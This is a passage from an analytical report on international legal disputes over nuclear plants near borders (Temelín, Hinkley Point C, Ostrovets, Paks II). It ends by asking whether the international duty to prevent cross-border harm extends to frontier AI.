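- preparation for severe accidents.

The goals on the pipes and the valves, where Austria wanted more evidence, had the most outside support. An EU working party on nuclear safety had made recommendations on both in a report that the member states' ambassadors endorsed in June 2001.

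### Steam pipes at 28.8 metres

Temelín's steam generators stand inside the containment. Pipes carry steam out through the containment wall to the turbine, and other pipes bring water back. At a height of 28.8 metres, these pipes run side by side for about 20 metres before reaching the main isolation valves. If a pipe bursts under high pressure, the escaping steam can make it whip about, and Austria feared that it would break the pipes next to it. The isolation valves could not stop such a leak because the break would be on the reactor's side of them.

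A reactor that loses steam through several pipes at once cools too quickly. Colder water is denser and slows neutrons more effectively, which speeds up the chain reaction. The sudden cooling also strains the steel vessel around the core.

The Czech experts mostly followed American practice. They calculated the stress along the pipes, found it very low, and assumed that the pipes could break only at certain welds near the two ends of the section. They designed restraints to hold the pipes if those welds failed. They said that tests in January 2001 had confirmed the quality of the equipment, and that they had calculated how fast the pipes would wear thin to decide how often to inspect them.

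The Commission's experts thought the Czech side clearly needed to supply further evidence, covering the rupture of several pipes together. The Czech side then announced a wider study of how the pipes could fail, better automated ultrasonic inspection, and a "break exclusion" case. Such a case has to show that a break is so unlikely that the plant need not be able to cope with one.

Austrian experts did not accept that approach. Break exclusion depends on inspectors finding every dangerous crack in time, and the Austrians doubted that the inspection methods at Temelín were good enough. Walls between the pipes would give protection even if an inspector missed a crack, but they are much harder to add after a plant is built than to include in its design. The Czech approach could still be adequate if the operator inspected the pipes properly for the life of the plant, which is why the Commission's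 experts called the inspection programme essential.

### Valves that might have to pass water

The same steam pipes have valves that open to release excess pressure. These valves normally pass steam, but if a tube inside a steam generator breaks, water from the reactor can enter the steam side, and the valves may have to pass a mixture of steam and water at high speed. Austria feared that a valve would jam open. Radioactive water could then escape outdoors without passing through the containment, and the reactor could lose the water it needs for cooling.

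The IAEA had already identified this weakness in all reactors of Temelín's type. In 2000 an association of western European regulators found that Temelín had not yet fully shown that the valves would work with a mixture of steam and water.

ČEZ relied on tests of similar valves. The French utility EDF had tested relief valves like Temelín's for the Slovak plant Mochovce. Siemens and the Russian manufacturer had tested a valve related to Temelín's safety valves. Engineers then used an American standard to judge whether Temelín's valves were similar enough for the results to apply. Austria could not fully check this reasoning because the companies kept the detailed test data secret. Ireland had the same problem when it sought the consultants' reports on the MOX plant.

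Austria also wanted extra isolation valves, which could shut off the pipe if a relief valve stuck open. The Czech regulator replied that the plant did not need them because the relief valves were designed to isolate the pipe. This answer is sufficient only if the relief valves close when they should, which was the point in dispute.

The Brussels agreement turned Austria's concerns about the pipes and valves into written safety goals, but it gave no independent body the job of deciding whether the Czech side had met them. In practice the Czech regulator decided when the evidence was good enough, and the plant operated on its judgment. The Czech authorities gave the plant final approval in late 2006, but in June 2007 Austria still maintained that the goals had not been met. The two governments did not settle these goals by agreement in those years.

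### Was the Brussels text a treaty?

Austria regarded the Brussels text as binding. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, and a head of government has authority to conclude one. Zeman and Schüssel signed the text as representatives of their countries, and Verheugen signed too, according to the Austrian Parliament's environment committee report (*Bericht des Umweltausschusses*). Austria also published the text in Part III of its federal law gazette, where it publishes treaties.

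The International Court of Justice's 1994 judgment in *Qatar v. Bahrain* supports this view. The Court held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were a treaty because they recorded commitments the governments had accepted. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to bind his country, but the Court gave more weight to the text he had signed.

In April 2007 the Czech government declared that the Melk Process "is not a treaty under international law" and therefore could not be terminated. It added that its ministers would continue to honour the commitments. According to a later Austrian Parliament document, Czech Prime Minister Mirek Topolánek told the Austrian magazine *profil* in January 2008 that he did not consider the agreement binding under international law.

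The best evidence for the Czech view is the plan to write Czech obligations on inspections and information into the accession treaty. If the Brussels text was already binding, the two governments would have had less need to repeat its contents in the treaty. Austria could reply that it wanted the obligations in the treaty to gain access to the European Court of Justice.

The Czech government's own wording also weakened its position. The resolution it adopted in April 2007 refers to "the obligations deriving from the conclusions of the Melk Process". This fits the Austrian reading better but is not conclusive, because a government can also use "obligations" for a political promise. The English version of a Czech government statement from June 2008 even calls the texts "bilateral treaties". That may be a loose translation, because the statement contrasts this description with Austria's view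 that the texts are binding under international law.

Austria probably has the stronger legal argument, because the signatures, detailed goals and exchange of concessions all resemble those of a treaty. But no court has ruled on the question.

### The failed accession protocol

Before the Czech Republic joined the EU, Austria tried to remove the doubt by getting a protocol on Temelín attached to the accession treaty. The protocol would have had the same force as the treaty, so the European Court could have ruled on whether the Czech Republic was complying.

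Nuclear Engineering International reported that the EU refused to support this. Radio Prague's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration* reported that the Czech delegation was satisfied with the deal on Temelín it brought home from the Copenhagen summit in December 2002.

Schüssel and the new Czech prime minister, Vladimír Špidla, settled for a one-sentence joint declaration that both countries would fulfil their obligations from the Melk Process and the agreement that followed it. Radio Prague's *Spidla satisfied with Temelin safety declaration* reported that Austria failed to get any mention of the European Court or the Euratom treaty. The governments attached the declaration to the accession treaty, but this did not give the Court authority over the safety goals.

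By the Copenhagen summit, Austria had lost much of its leverage because it had let the energy chapter close a year earlier, on the understanding that the accession treaty would contain Czech obligations. To get more, Schüssel would have had to threaten to block the whole enlargement, which would also have delayed the accession of nine other countries.

### No court to decide on compliance

Once the Czech Republic joined the EU on 1 May 2004, Austria could no longer threaten to keep it out. The Brussels text named no court or arbitrator, so Austria needed Czech consent for any lawsuit based on it. This included a case at the International Court of Justice, whose general jurisdiction Austria had accepted but the Czech Republic had not.

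When one state breaches a treaty, the other can sometimes respond without going to court, by suspending an obligation it owes the first. EU membership made this much harder too. EU law forbids members to retaliate against one another by breaking EU rules, so Austria could not lawfully close its border to Czech goods. Austria's bargaining power had come from the Czech Republic's bid to join the EU, and once the Czech Republic was a member, EU rules protected it from Austrian pressure.

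Austrian politicians nevertheless kept calling for a lawsuit. In December 2006, after Temelín's final approval, all parties in the Austrian Parliament supported a resolution telling the government to demand proof that the Czech Republic had carried out the remaining safety measures, and to take international legal action if Prague gave none. The government sent a letter but did not sue. The province of Upper Austria had already sued ČEZ in the Austrian courts.

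### Opposite answers in June 2007

In a diplomatic note of 4 June 2007, Chancellor Alfred Gusenbauer and the environment minister, Josef Pröll, told Prague that the Czech Republic had not achieved the safety goals and so had not met its obligations. Prague replied on 19 June that it had done both. The campaign group atomstopp printed extracts from the two letters side by side under the heading of immovable positions.

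Austrian Chancellor Alfred Gusenbauer and Czech Prime Minister Mirek Topolánek met in Prague on 27 February 2007 and agreed to set up a joint commission (UPI, 2007). Gusenbauer hoped that visits by its members would reduce the hostility between the countries. Earlier that month, activists had protested at a border crossing and urged the Austrian government to take legal action.

Members of both parliaments sat on the commission, with experts to assist them. It met in Prague in July 2007, in Vienna in September, in České Budějovice in December and finally at Melk on 9 June 2008. The Czech government's account of the results is mixed:

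- **Severe accidents.** The experts resolved their differences over how to calculate the radiation released by exceptional accidents, and over the instructions that staff would follow to limit the damage.
- **Earthquakes.** They reached only a partial solution, because they were still working through the results of a research project. The commission asked both governments to pay for more research.
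- **Other safety issues.** Some remained unresolved, and the commission recommended following them for as long as the plant operates.
- **Legal status.** The two sides did not agree on whether the Melk and Brussels texts were binding.

The agreement on severe accidents was an improvement on 2001, when Austrian experts asked to see the plant's emergency procedures. The Czech side answered that western countries did not usually review one another's operating documents. It feared that outsiders unfamiliar with the methods would misunderstand the documents, but it was willing to give Austria the information needed for Austria's own emergency planning. By 2008, according to the Czech government, the Austrian members appreciated how readily Czech experts had supplied all the data the commission required.

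While the commission was still working, the Austrian parliament moved away from demanding a lawsuit. On 13 March 2008 it had before it a motion to sue the Czech Republic at once (Austrian Parliament, agenda, 2008), but it adopted a milder resolution that day. In that resolution (Austrian Parliament, *Entschließung*), deputies asked the government to keep insisting that the Brussels agreement was binding, support the joint commission and reassess Czech compliance once the commission had finished. They also asked it to use EU law, the Espoo Convention and the two countries' amended agreement on nuclear information.

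Some Austrian politicians remained unconvinced. The later parliamentary document that mentions Topolánek's interview also contains the complaint that there was still no sign the Czechs were doing enough on the open safety measures.

On this evidence, the Czech Republic kept its procedural promises better than its technical ones, or at least their fulfilment is easier to show. It held the talks, carried out the impact assessment and supplied information. At least one technical goal, on severe accidents, led to substantial agreement between the experts. It is less clear whether the Czech Republic met the others, because Austria wanted a higher standard of proof than the Czech regulator required and nobody had the authority to decide which standard applied.

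### The Czech case

Czech governments argued that choosing an energy source was a sovereign decision, and Austria did not dispute this. Several of the EU members deciding on the Czech application to join also ran reactors, so demanding that Temelín close would have set a condition they did not meet themselves.

They also argued that a country's own regulator should decide whether its plants are safe. The Commission's experts agreed that western countries leave licensing solely to the national authority, and noted that some of Austria's questions went against this principle. The Czech regulator, the State Office for Nuclear Safety (SÚJB), had examined the disputed equipment and considered the relief valves fit for both steam and water.

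Outside reviewers supported parts of the Czech case. The IAEA team found the plant in quite good condition and praised its emergency preparation, but wanted improvements in maintenance, self-assessment and quality assurance. The EU working party classed the dispute over the reactor vessel as having "low to moderate safety significance".

That dispute was about timing. Neutrons from the core gradually make the vessel's steel brittle, and cold water entering a hot vessel under pressure could make a crack spread. Austria thought ČEZ should have completed a full analysis before the first reactor started. ČEZ had set cautious limits on pressure and temperature, which it considered sufficient for at least five years, and planned to do the full analysis in that time using steel samples kept inside the reactor. A new vessel is not yet brittle, so the Czech position was reasonable, provided ČEZ did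 the work on schedule.

Alexandr Vondra, the Czech deputy prime minister for European affairs, said in April 2007 that the information his government gave Austria was "absolutely above-standard" and had essentially no parallel in Europe. This is plausible, since by the spring of 2001 Austrian experts had raised 29 subjects with the Czech side and received answers, far more than Ireland had obtained on the MOX plant by then. Vondra wanted to replace the special arrangement with an ordinary information agreement, but recognised that Austria was not ready.

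The most serious Czech charge was that Austria used safety as a pretext for opposing nuclear power. The Czech government noted in 2008 that Austria had repeatedly said during the negotiations that it fundamentally opposed nuclear energy. The petition and the parliamentary text in favour of a veto are strong evidence that some Austrian politicians had this motive, since both were demands for closure whatever the safety experts found.

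But an anti-nuclear motive does not show that Austria's objections were wrong. The IAEA, western regulators and the EU working party had all raised the problem of the valves, and none of them was trying to abolish nuclear power. Schüssel also gave up his strongest means of forcing Temelín to shut down when he agreed to close the energy chapter. The charge of an anti-nuclear motive fits the Austrian campaign for a veto much better than it fits the list of seven goals. It also helps explain why Czech officials expected that no amount of evidence would satisfy Austria.

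### What remains as Temelín expands

Austrian and Czech officials still meet every year under an intergovernmental agreement on nuclear information. SÚJB's *List of Bilateral Cooperation with Neighbouring Countries* still includes the Melk Process, with its conclusions and a plan for carrying them out. The annual meetings are more secure than the Melk Process because neither side disputes the legal status of the agreement behind them.

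For new projects, Austria now relies mainly on the Espoo Convention, which the Czech Republic joined in 2001, and on EU impact assessment rules. Both let Austria comment before the Czech authorities decide, which the Melk agreement could not do for the first two reactors. In 2008 the Czech Republic notified Austria of a plan for two more large reactors at Temelín. *KKW Temelín 3 & 4* (Wenisch, Hirsch and Decker, 2011), written for the Austrian government, documents the consultations that experts and officials held in Prague in January and May 2011. The Czech environment ministry issued its opinion on the project in January 2013. ČEZ cancelled the tender the following year because it could not count on a high enough price for the electricity.

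The Czech government has since returned to nuclear expansion. When it chose the South Korean company KHNP in 2024 to build two reactors at Dukovany, another Czech nuclear site, it kept the option of two more at Temelín. ČEZ also selected the British company Rolls-Royce SMR to supply small modular reactors, which can be partly assembled in a factory, and wants to build the first at Temelín.

Austria is taking part in the impact assessment for the small reactor. An Austrian expert opinion, *Fachstellungnahme Neue Kernkraftanlage SMR*, sets out what Austria wants the environmental report to contain. The aim is to prevent or minimise significant harm to Austria. In 2025 Austrian experts also assessed a plan to enlarge Temelín's spent fuel store. Becker, Decker and Mraz (2025) gave a first opinion in *Erweiterung Zwischenlager Temelín Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfung* and completed a concluding one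 the same year.

These procedures involve Austria earlier and more regularly than in 2000. The Czech authorities must take its comments into account, but they can approve the reactors over its objections. Austria can also no longer offer its vote on Czech EU membership in exchange for design changes.

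## Have neighbours of other nuclear plants done better?

The province of Upper Austria sued ČEZ, Temelín's operator, while the Austrian and Czech governments were still bargaining over the plant. Other challengers have since contested new reactors in Britain, Belarus and Hungary, but none of them stopped a plant. Austria did overturn the approval of Hungary's subsidy for two reactors at Paks, but it won on public contract rules, not safety.

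| Challenge | Demand | Result | Effect on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temelín, nuisance suit | An order to end the radiation risk to Austrian land | The European Court ruled against such an order | None |
| Hinkley Point C, Espoo Convention | Notice and consultation | A finding of breach, and a late chance to comment | None |
| Ostrovets, Espoo Convention | Proper consultation and a justified choice of site | Repeated findings of breach | Both reactors started |
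| Hinkley Point C, state aid | Annulment of the subsidy's approval | Austria lost in 2020 | None |
| Paks II, state aid | Annulment of the subsidy's approval | Austria won in 2025 | Hungary needs a new approval, but the Court did not order work to stop |

### Upper Austria sues as a landowner

Upper Austria owns farmland with an agricultural college on it, about 60 km from Temelín. On 31 July 2001 it sued ČEZ, the plant's operator, in the regional court in Linz. The Austrian Civil Code lets landowners forbid a neighbour's smoke, noise and similar nuisances if these exceed normal local levels and significantly interfere with the use of the land. According to the European Court of Justice's *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2006), the province wanted ČEZ to end any radiation on its land, or at least any risk of it, beyond what a plant run to current technical standards would cause. If the province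 had won, an Austrian court could have ordered ČEZ to modify the plant or, if that proved impossible, to shut it.

ČEZ objected that Austrian courts had no authority over the case and that an Austrian order would violate Czech sovereignty. The Austrian Supreme Court asked the European Court about the Brussels Convention, a treaty on which country's courts hear civil cases. The treaty gives the courts of the country where land lies exclusive authority over disputes about rights in that land. In May 2006 the European Court held that the suit was not such a dispute, because the issues would have been much the same if the claimant had sued to protect its health instead of its fields.

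The suit continued despite this ruling. The Czech Republic had not joined the Brussels Convention when the province sued, so Austrian courts could apply Austria's own rules on jurisdiction to a Czech company.

Temelín's licence was a more serious obstacle. Under the Civil Code, neighbours cannot stop a nuisance from an officially authorised installation and can only claim compensation. On 4 April 2006 the Austrian Supreme Court held that only Austrian licences gave an operator this protection. It saw no reason to limit Austrian landowners' rights for the benefit of a foreign economy. The province could therefore seek an order to stop a nuisance from Temelín, which it could not have obtained against a licensed Austrian factory.

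The Oberster Gerichtshof's *RS OGH 2006/4/4 1Ob5/06a* (2006), a summary of a Supreme Court ruling from the same day, requires the claimant to prove that harm from a foreign nuclear plant is a serious and direct threat, even though the operator has better access to the evidence. Ireland had faced the same difficulty over the MOX plant.

### Why the Czech licence counted

The Linz court doubted that EU law allowed Austria to treat foreign licences differently, and it referred the question to the European Court of Justice. In *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009), the European Court held that EU law did not allow this. The rule on licences did not mention nationality, but companies that run plants abroad are usually foreign, so it in effect discriminated against foreigners. Austria could not justify this by a wish to protect its own economy.

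Austria could not rely on public health either, because the Czech licence was part of a shared European system. The Euratom treaty provides for basic radiation standards, and the Commission can check how member states monitor radioactivity, as it did at Temelín in 2004 and 2005. In November 2005 it also concluded that a plan for disposing of the plant's radioactive waste was not liable to cause significant contamination in another member state. If Austria thought the system was failing, it could ask for stricter standards or sue the Czech Republic for breaking the treaty.

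The Temelin ruling concerned equal treatment. World Nuclear News' *Austrian courts cannot shut Temelin* described it too broadly, reporting that the Linz court had no power over organisations operating in another member state. The province could still claim compensation for actual damage. Austria might also have tried removing the protection for its own licensed factories, so that the same rule applied to everyone. But this would have exposed Austrian industry to similar suits, and France had argued that Euratom law ruled out an order against a properly licensed foreign plant in any case.

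The Austrian chancellery, the Bundeskanzleramt, objected that the European Court had relied entirely on the Linz court's narrow account of Austrian law. Austria had argued that even an Austrian licence gives no protection if the neighbours took no part in the licensing procedure, or if life or health is at risk. If so, the law discriminated less than the Court assumed. The Court answered that national courts interpret national law, so it had to accept the Linz court's description.

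*Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* treats the case as a dispute about who ultimately decides the level of radiation protection. The Court left that decision on Temelín to the Czech authorities, within European standards. It relied on those common standards and the Commission's checks, so its reasoning gives a court outside the EU no grounds to respect a foreign licence. The suit had no visible effect on the plant, which had operated at full capacity since 2003.

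### How the Espoo Convention works

A nuisance suit usually comes after a government has licensed a plant, but the Espoo Convention of 1991 is meant to involve neighbours earlier. Its procedure is much like the one in the International Law Commission's draft articles, but the convention binds the states that have joined it. If a project is likely to cause significant harm across a border, the source state must notify the exposed state no later than it informs its own public. The exposed state's authorities and public can comment on the environmental impact assessment. After consultations, the source state must send the exposed state its decision with reasons.

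The Czech Republic used this procedure when it planned to enlarge the spent fuel store at Temelín. Its environment ministry notified Austria, and Upper Austria later announced the final decision to its residents in *Erweiterung der Lagerkapazität des Zwischenlagers für abgebrannten Kernbrennstoff am Standort AKW Temelín*.

An Implementation Committee examines whether states follow the convention. A government can complain to it about another government, and the committee can also open a case itself. Its findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, where all the member states can adopt them as a decision. The meeting declared in 2019 that such decisions are binding, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019). But neither the committee nor the meeting can fine a state or suspend its project.

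### Hinkley Point C: consultation after consent

Hinkley Point C is a plant with two large reactors on the Bristol Channel, about 150 miles from the Irish coast. Britain did not expect significant effects abroad and gave planning consent on 19 March 2013 without first notifying the countries that an accident might affect. Norway, Iceland, the Netherlands and Austria argued that the wind could carry fallout from an accident across Europe, according to the consumer website SimplySwitch.

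The committee took up the case itself. It first expressed a "profound suspicion of non-compliance", Energy Voice reported, and later found that Britain had failed in its duty to consult. It recommended that Britain discuss with states that might be affected whether notification would still be useful.

Construction had begun by then. The committee next invited Britain to "consider refraining" from work until it knew whether notification was useful, which was weaker than the request to suspend construction described in the Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*. The committee worried that continued building might influence the states being consulted and make the result of any assessment irrelevant. Austria had faced the same problem at Temelín.

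In June 2017 the parties met in Minsk to consider the findings on Hinkley Point C, Ostrovets and ageing reactors in Ukraine, but they endorsed no decision, according to EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017). Six weeks later the British energy ministry, BEIS, wrote to Germany. In *Espoo Implemenation Committee Recommendations* (2017), BEIS denied that Britain had committed any breach but offered Germany environmental information about Hinkley Point C and 12 weeks to comment. It promised to publish a summary of the comments and its response to any substantial issues. It also said that if scientific evidence showed significant harm abroad was likely, Britain would look at how its regulators might deal with that harm.

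That offer came more than four years after consent. Britain's promise about later decisions was more useful. If the developer applied for a material change to the consent, Britain would inform Germany even if it expected no significant harm there, so Germany's notice would not depend on Britain's view of the risk.

The parties finally adopted the decision against Britain in February 2019, with a three-quarters majority. By then Britain had lost another case before the compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, which also covers public participation in environmental decisions. According to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, the committee held that authorities must consider how bad a nuclear accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small". This supports the International Law Commission's view that a small chance of a disaster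 can count as a risk. The British government replied that it had consulted the public extensively and was confident the plant would not significantly harm any other country's environment.

In July 2017, the Irish government told the Oireachtas that Ireland was not a party to the Aarhus case.

Neither ruling stopped construction, which was still under way in late 2025, according to Enerdata's *UK regulator approves 945 MW Hinkley Point B nuclear plant decommissioning* (2025). The plant is years late and over budget, but there is no sign that its neighbours caused this. When EDF, the French company developing it, raised its cost estimate by between £1.9 billion and £2.9 billion in 2019, Enerdata attributed the increase to difficult ground conditions.

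### Ostrovets: repeated findings and a closed market

Belarus built two Russian reactors at Ostrovets (also spelled Astravyets), about 50 km from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Unlike Britain, it involved its neighbour in an impact assessment, which Lithuania joined in 2008. Lithuania's environment minister said Belarus had not answered his country's questions about nuclear safety and environmental rules despite many official requests, according to 15min's *Lithuania's concerns over Astravyets nuclear facility are justified*. Lithuania complained to the Espoo committee in June 2011.

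In June 2014 the parties to the Espoo Convention decided that Belarus had been in breach when it began construction (Mitev, 2014, *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*). They asked Belarus to cooperate with Lithuania and to approach the IAEA for an independent assessment. An IAEA mission examined the plant's protection against external hazards in 2017, and European regulators reviewed its safety margins in 2018 and recommended improvements. Lithuania objected mainly to the site, which no review could change because the plant was already being built.

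The parties ruled on the site on 7 February 2019. The assessment mentioned other possible sites and criteria for choosing between them, but did not give enough information to justify choosing Ostrovets, according to Charter97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*. This decision also needed a vote. Belarus urged the parties to prevent "political manipulation" of the convention, the state news agency BelTA reported in *Belarus urges to prevent political manipulation of Espoo Convention instruments*.

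The finding was based specifically on the missing justification for the site, which was missing whatever Lithuania's motives were. The accusation of politics did have some grounds, since Lithuania opposed the plant itself and had lobbied other EU governments for a common position.

Belarus connected the first reactor to the grid in November 2020. The following month, the parties reaffirmed that Belarus had breached the Espoo Convention. The second reactor started in 2023, and that December the parties reaffirmed the finding again, this time unanimously, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). Both governments still send the committee annual reports and comment on each other's.

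Lithuania could also restrict electricity imports without Belarus's consent. In April 2017 its parliament passed a law to keep electricity produced by unsafe foreign nuclear plants off the Lithuanian market. When the first Ostrovets reactor began supplying power in 2020, Lithuania stopped buying electricity from Belarus.

The Espoo ruling helped defend the boycott. The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019) quotes a statement calling the ruling "hard proof" that Belarus had violated international law. The breaches concerned consultation and the choice of site, so the ruling may not have proved that the plant was unsafe.

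The boycott denied Belarus a nearby export market but did not make it close the plant, since it could use the electricity at home. The boycott was also hard to enforce at first. Lithuania shared a grid with Belarus, Russia and the other Baltic states, and Latvia kept buying electricity from Russia, so Lithuania could not rule out that some of the power came from Ostrovets. The Baltic states left that grid in February 2025.

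### Older reactors under the convention

The Espoo Convention may matter more for future decisions about existing plants. In December 2020 its parties adopted guidance on when a government must assess the cross-border effects of extending an old reactor's life. An exposed state can use this guidance without having to argue about a half-built plant.

The committee has since found against France, which has far more reactors than Britain or Belarus. In June 2023 the French regulator extended the life of the Tricastin-1 reactor without a cross-border assessment. The committee found in November 2025 that this breached the convention, according to *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) by Joint Project, a network of groups critical of nuclear power. The parties are due to consider the finding in December 2026.

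### Austria attacks the subsidy for Hinkley Point C

New reactors cost so much that governments often help to pay for them. Within the EU, a government generally needs the Commission's approval for such a subsidy, and any member state can challenge the approval in the EU courts. Austria could therefore go to court without the other country's consent, which it could not do over Temelín's safety goals.

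The Commission approved Britain's support for Hinkley Point C in October 2014, and Austria asked the courts to annul the approval. Lexxion's *The Common European Interest and the Environmental Impact of State Aid* points out that member states hardly ever challenge one another's planned aid. Austria argued that promoting nuclear power was not in the EU's common interest. It also relied on environmental principles, including precaution and the rule that polluters should pay. Six member states intervened on the Commission's side.

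The General Court, the lower court, rejected the challenge in 2018. It relied partly on each member state's right to choose its energy sources, according to EUbusiness. Austria appealed and lost on 22 September 2020 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice confirms the Commission decision approving United Kingdom aid*, 2020). The judges held that aid can be approved without serving a common EU interest, and that the environmental principles do not always rule out subsidies for nuclear plants.

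The judges did accept that the Commission may not approve aid for a nuclear project that breaks EU environmental law, which could help a future challenger. An exposed state would have to identify a specific breach, because general objections to nuclear power had not been enough.

### The Paks II judgment of September 2025

Hungary wants two new reactors at Paks, on the Danube, to replace four older ones. The Hungarian state would pay for them and give them to a state-owned company, MVM Paks II. Most of the money would come from a Russian loan of up to €10 billion, and Hungary would add €2.5 billion. It gave the construction contract to a Russian company without inviting other bids. The Commission approved the aid in March 2017.

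Austria challenged the approval and lost in the General Court in November 2022. On 11 September 2025 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and annulled the approval (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission’s decision to approve aid*, 2025). It held that the Commission should have checked whether awarding the contract without a tender complied with EU procurement rules. The contract was "inextricably linked" to the aid, because the aid consisted of giving MVM Paks II the reactors that the Russian company would build. A tender might also have changed the reactors' cost or characteristics, and therefore how much MVM Paks II benefited.

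The Commission had said that the award was lawful anyway, citing an earlier investigation of the contract, opened in 2015 and closed without finding a breach. The Court held that the Commission had not explained its reasons by citing that investigation.

Austria won on the narrow ground that the European Commission had not properly checked and explained whether Hungary's choice of builder without a tender complied with EU procurement rules. The Court did not decide whether Hungary should have held a tender, and reactor safety played no part in its reasoning. Austria could not have used this ground if Hungary had chosen its builder by open tender.

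The judgment also came eight years after the approval, and an appeal does not normally suspend the decision being challenged. On the day of the ruling, the Hungarian foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said it would "not restrict or slow to any degree" the project, according to XpatLoop's *CJEU Annuls EC Decision for Aid to Upgrade Hungary's Nuclear Power Plant* (2025). Joint Project, in *The EU Court strikes down state aid for Paks II* (2025), expected the Commission to begin a new approval procedure and thought the project's future was doubtful. It also noted that Paks II was already a decade late and much more expensive than the 2014 contracts provided for, so Austria's lawsuit cannot explain most of the delay.

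Szijjártó's statement played down a real legal problem, because Hungary cannot lawfully grant the aid without a valid approval. But the Commission can approve the aid again, without any change to the reactors, if it examines the contract properly, finds that the direct award was lawful and gives adequate reasons.

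## Does the duty to prevent cross-border harm cover frontier AI?

In the nuclear disputes, governments argued about the size of the risk, the procedure for handling it and which court could hear the case, but they did not have to argue about whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm covered nuclear plants. A state that fears another country's frontier AI would first have to argue that the duty covers AI, because no treaty or international court has yet applied it to AI. The state has a good argument if an AI system could kill people or destroy property abroad, but a much weaker one if the harm stays within computer networks, markets or elections.

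### The 2025 climate opinion

The International Law Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities to its 2001 draft articles but decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date. The articles therefore apply to any activity that meets their conditions, and the two states need not share a border. If a company carries out the activity, its government must set up and apply suitable regulation but need not get involved in operations. These rules would suit frontier AI, since private companies build most of the leading models and people use them worldwide.

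In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that the duty "is not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm". Some governments had argued that it was. A risk of significant harm can also come from the combined acts of many states and private actors, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share. States must assess the possible cumulative effects of activities under their control.

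Other parts of the opinion would help a state worried about AI. A government can be responsible for its own failure to regulate a company, so a claimant need not show that the company acted for the state. The claimant needs to prove that the breach caused damage only if it seeks compensation. A state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The Court added that non-binding standards can help to define due diligence, so a voluntary standard for testing AI models might one day serve as evidence of what due diligence requires.

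But an advisory opinion does not bind states, and the Court consistently described this as a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. An AI system that empties foreign bank accounts does not obviously harm the environment. The Court also called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" because science had indisputably established the risk. It relied on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and there is no equivalent body of agreed findings on AI. A court might therefore accept that the duty covers AI but require less care from the source state than it would for greenhouse gas emissions.

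A state at risk could rely on the rule in *Corfu Channel*, which protects other states' rights in general, not only their environment. However, that rule covers only what a state *knowingly* allows on its territory, and a government may know little about what a company's model can do.

### What lawyers have argued about AI

*Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) applies due diligence obligations directly to the use of AI technologies. It is a chapter in a handbook on AI and warfare, written in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

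In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the boldest claim, that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree on the probability, but consider any risk above zero enough because the harm would be so great. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, which has a different legal basis from the duty between neighbouring states. They also argue that a state must address threats to life abroad that arise from AI development on its territory.

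The climate opinion supports only part of this. The Court accepted precaution as an integral part of due diligence, but used it to decide how much care states must take when they already have a duty to prevent environmental harm. It did not derive from this a separate duty to regulate every technology with some chance of catastrophe. The extinction argument would also offer little help to a government worried about attacks on its hospitals or power grid.

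In *International Law for a Fragile World*, Sergey Sayapin, a law professor in Kazakhstan, proposes changing due diligence into a continuous obligation to look for and manage risks, with mandatory risk assessments for high-impact AI systems. He argues that the law concentrates on individual acts, while technological harm often comes from many systems interacting. An exposed state could use his proposal when negotiating a treaty, but not as evidence that the obligation already exists.

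Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed a new international AI agency in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021). It would be modelled on the IAEA and would enforce "red lines", for example against AI that nobody can contain. He thought national rules would not be enough, partly because it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular country.

### The "physical consequences" limit

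The International Law Commission limited its draft articles to harm from an activity's "physical consequences" to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. A state could not rely on the articles if foreign AI put its citizens out of work, crashed its stock market or flooded its elections with fake recordings.

The commentary adds that the activity must itself have a physical quality and that the harm must result from that quality. The Commission gave the example of a weapons stockpile, which falls within the articles because the explosives might blow up by accident, but not because someone might use the weapons in a war. A data centre has physical qualities too, such as its heat and its demand for electricity and water, but these are not why other countries fear frontier AI. On a strict reading, the articles would exclude a model even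 if its output led to deaths abroad.

This limit does not settle the matter, because the Commission adopted it for its own draft, not to define the whole customary duty. The articles also have limited authority. According to a UN paper by the Commission's former rapporteur, the General Assembly only "took note" of them.

Some experts think a cyber operation can cause cross-border harm without damaging objects or injuring people. *Transboundary harm*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, reports that this was the agreed view of the lawyers who prepared the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of international law in cyberspace. But they were giving their own opinions, and states make customary law through what they do and what they accept as binding.

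The argument for including AI is strongest where people die or property is destroyed, because the draft articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment. It would also be odd if a state's duty to prevent deaths across its borders covered fumes from its factories but not software from its companies.

### Governments disagree about due diligence in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They adopted this as a voluntary norm. Governments have since disagreed about whether international law also requires it:

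- **The Netherlands** stated in 2019 that due diligence is an obligation in its own right, and that a state that breaches it may be acting unlawfully.
- **Japan** said in 2021 that states have a due diligence obligation regarding cyber operations.
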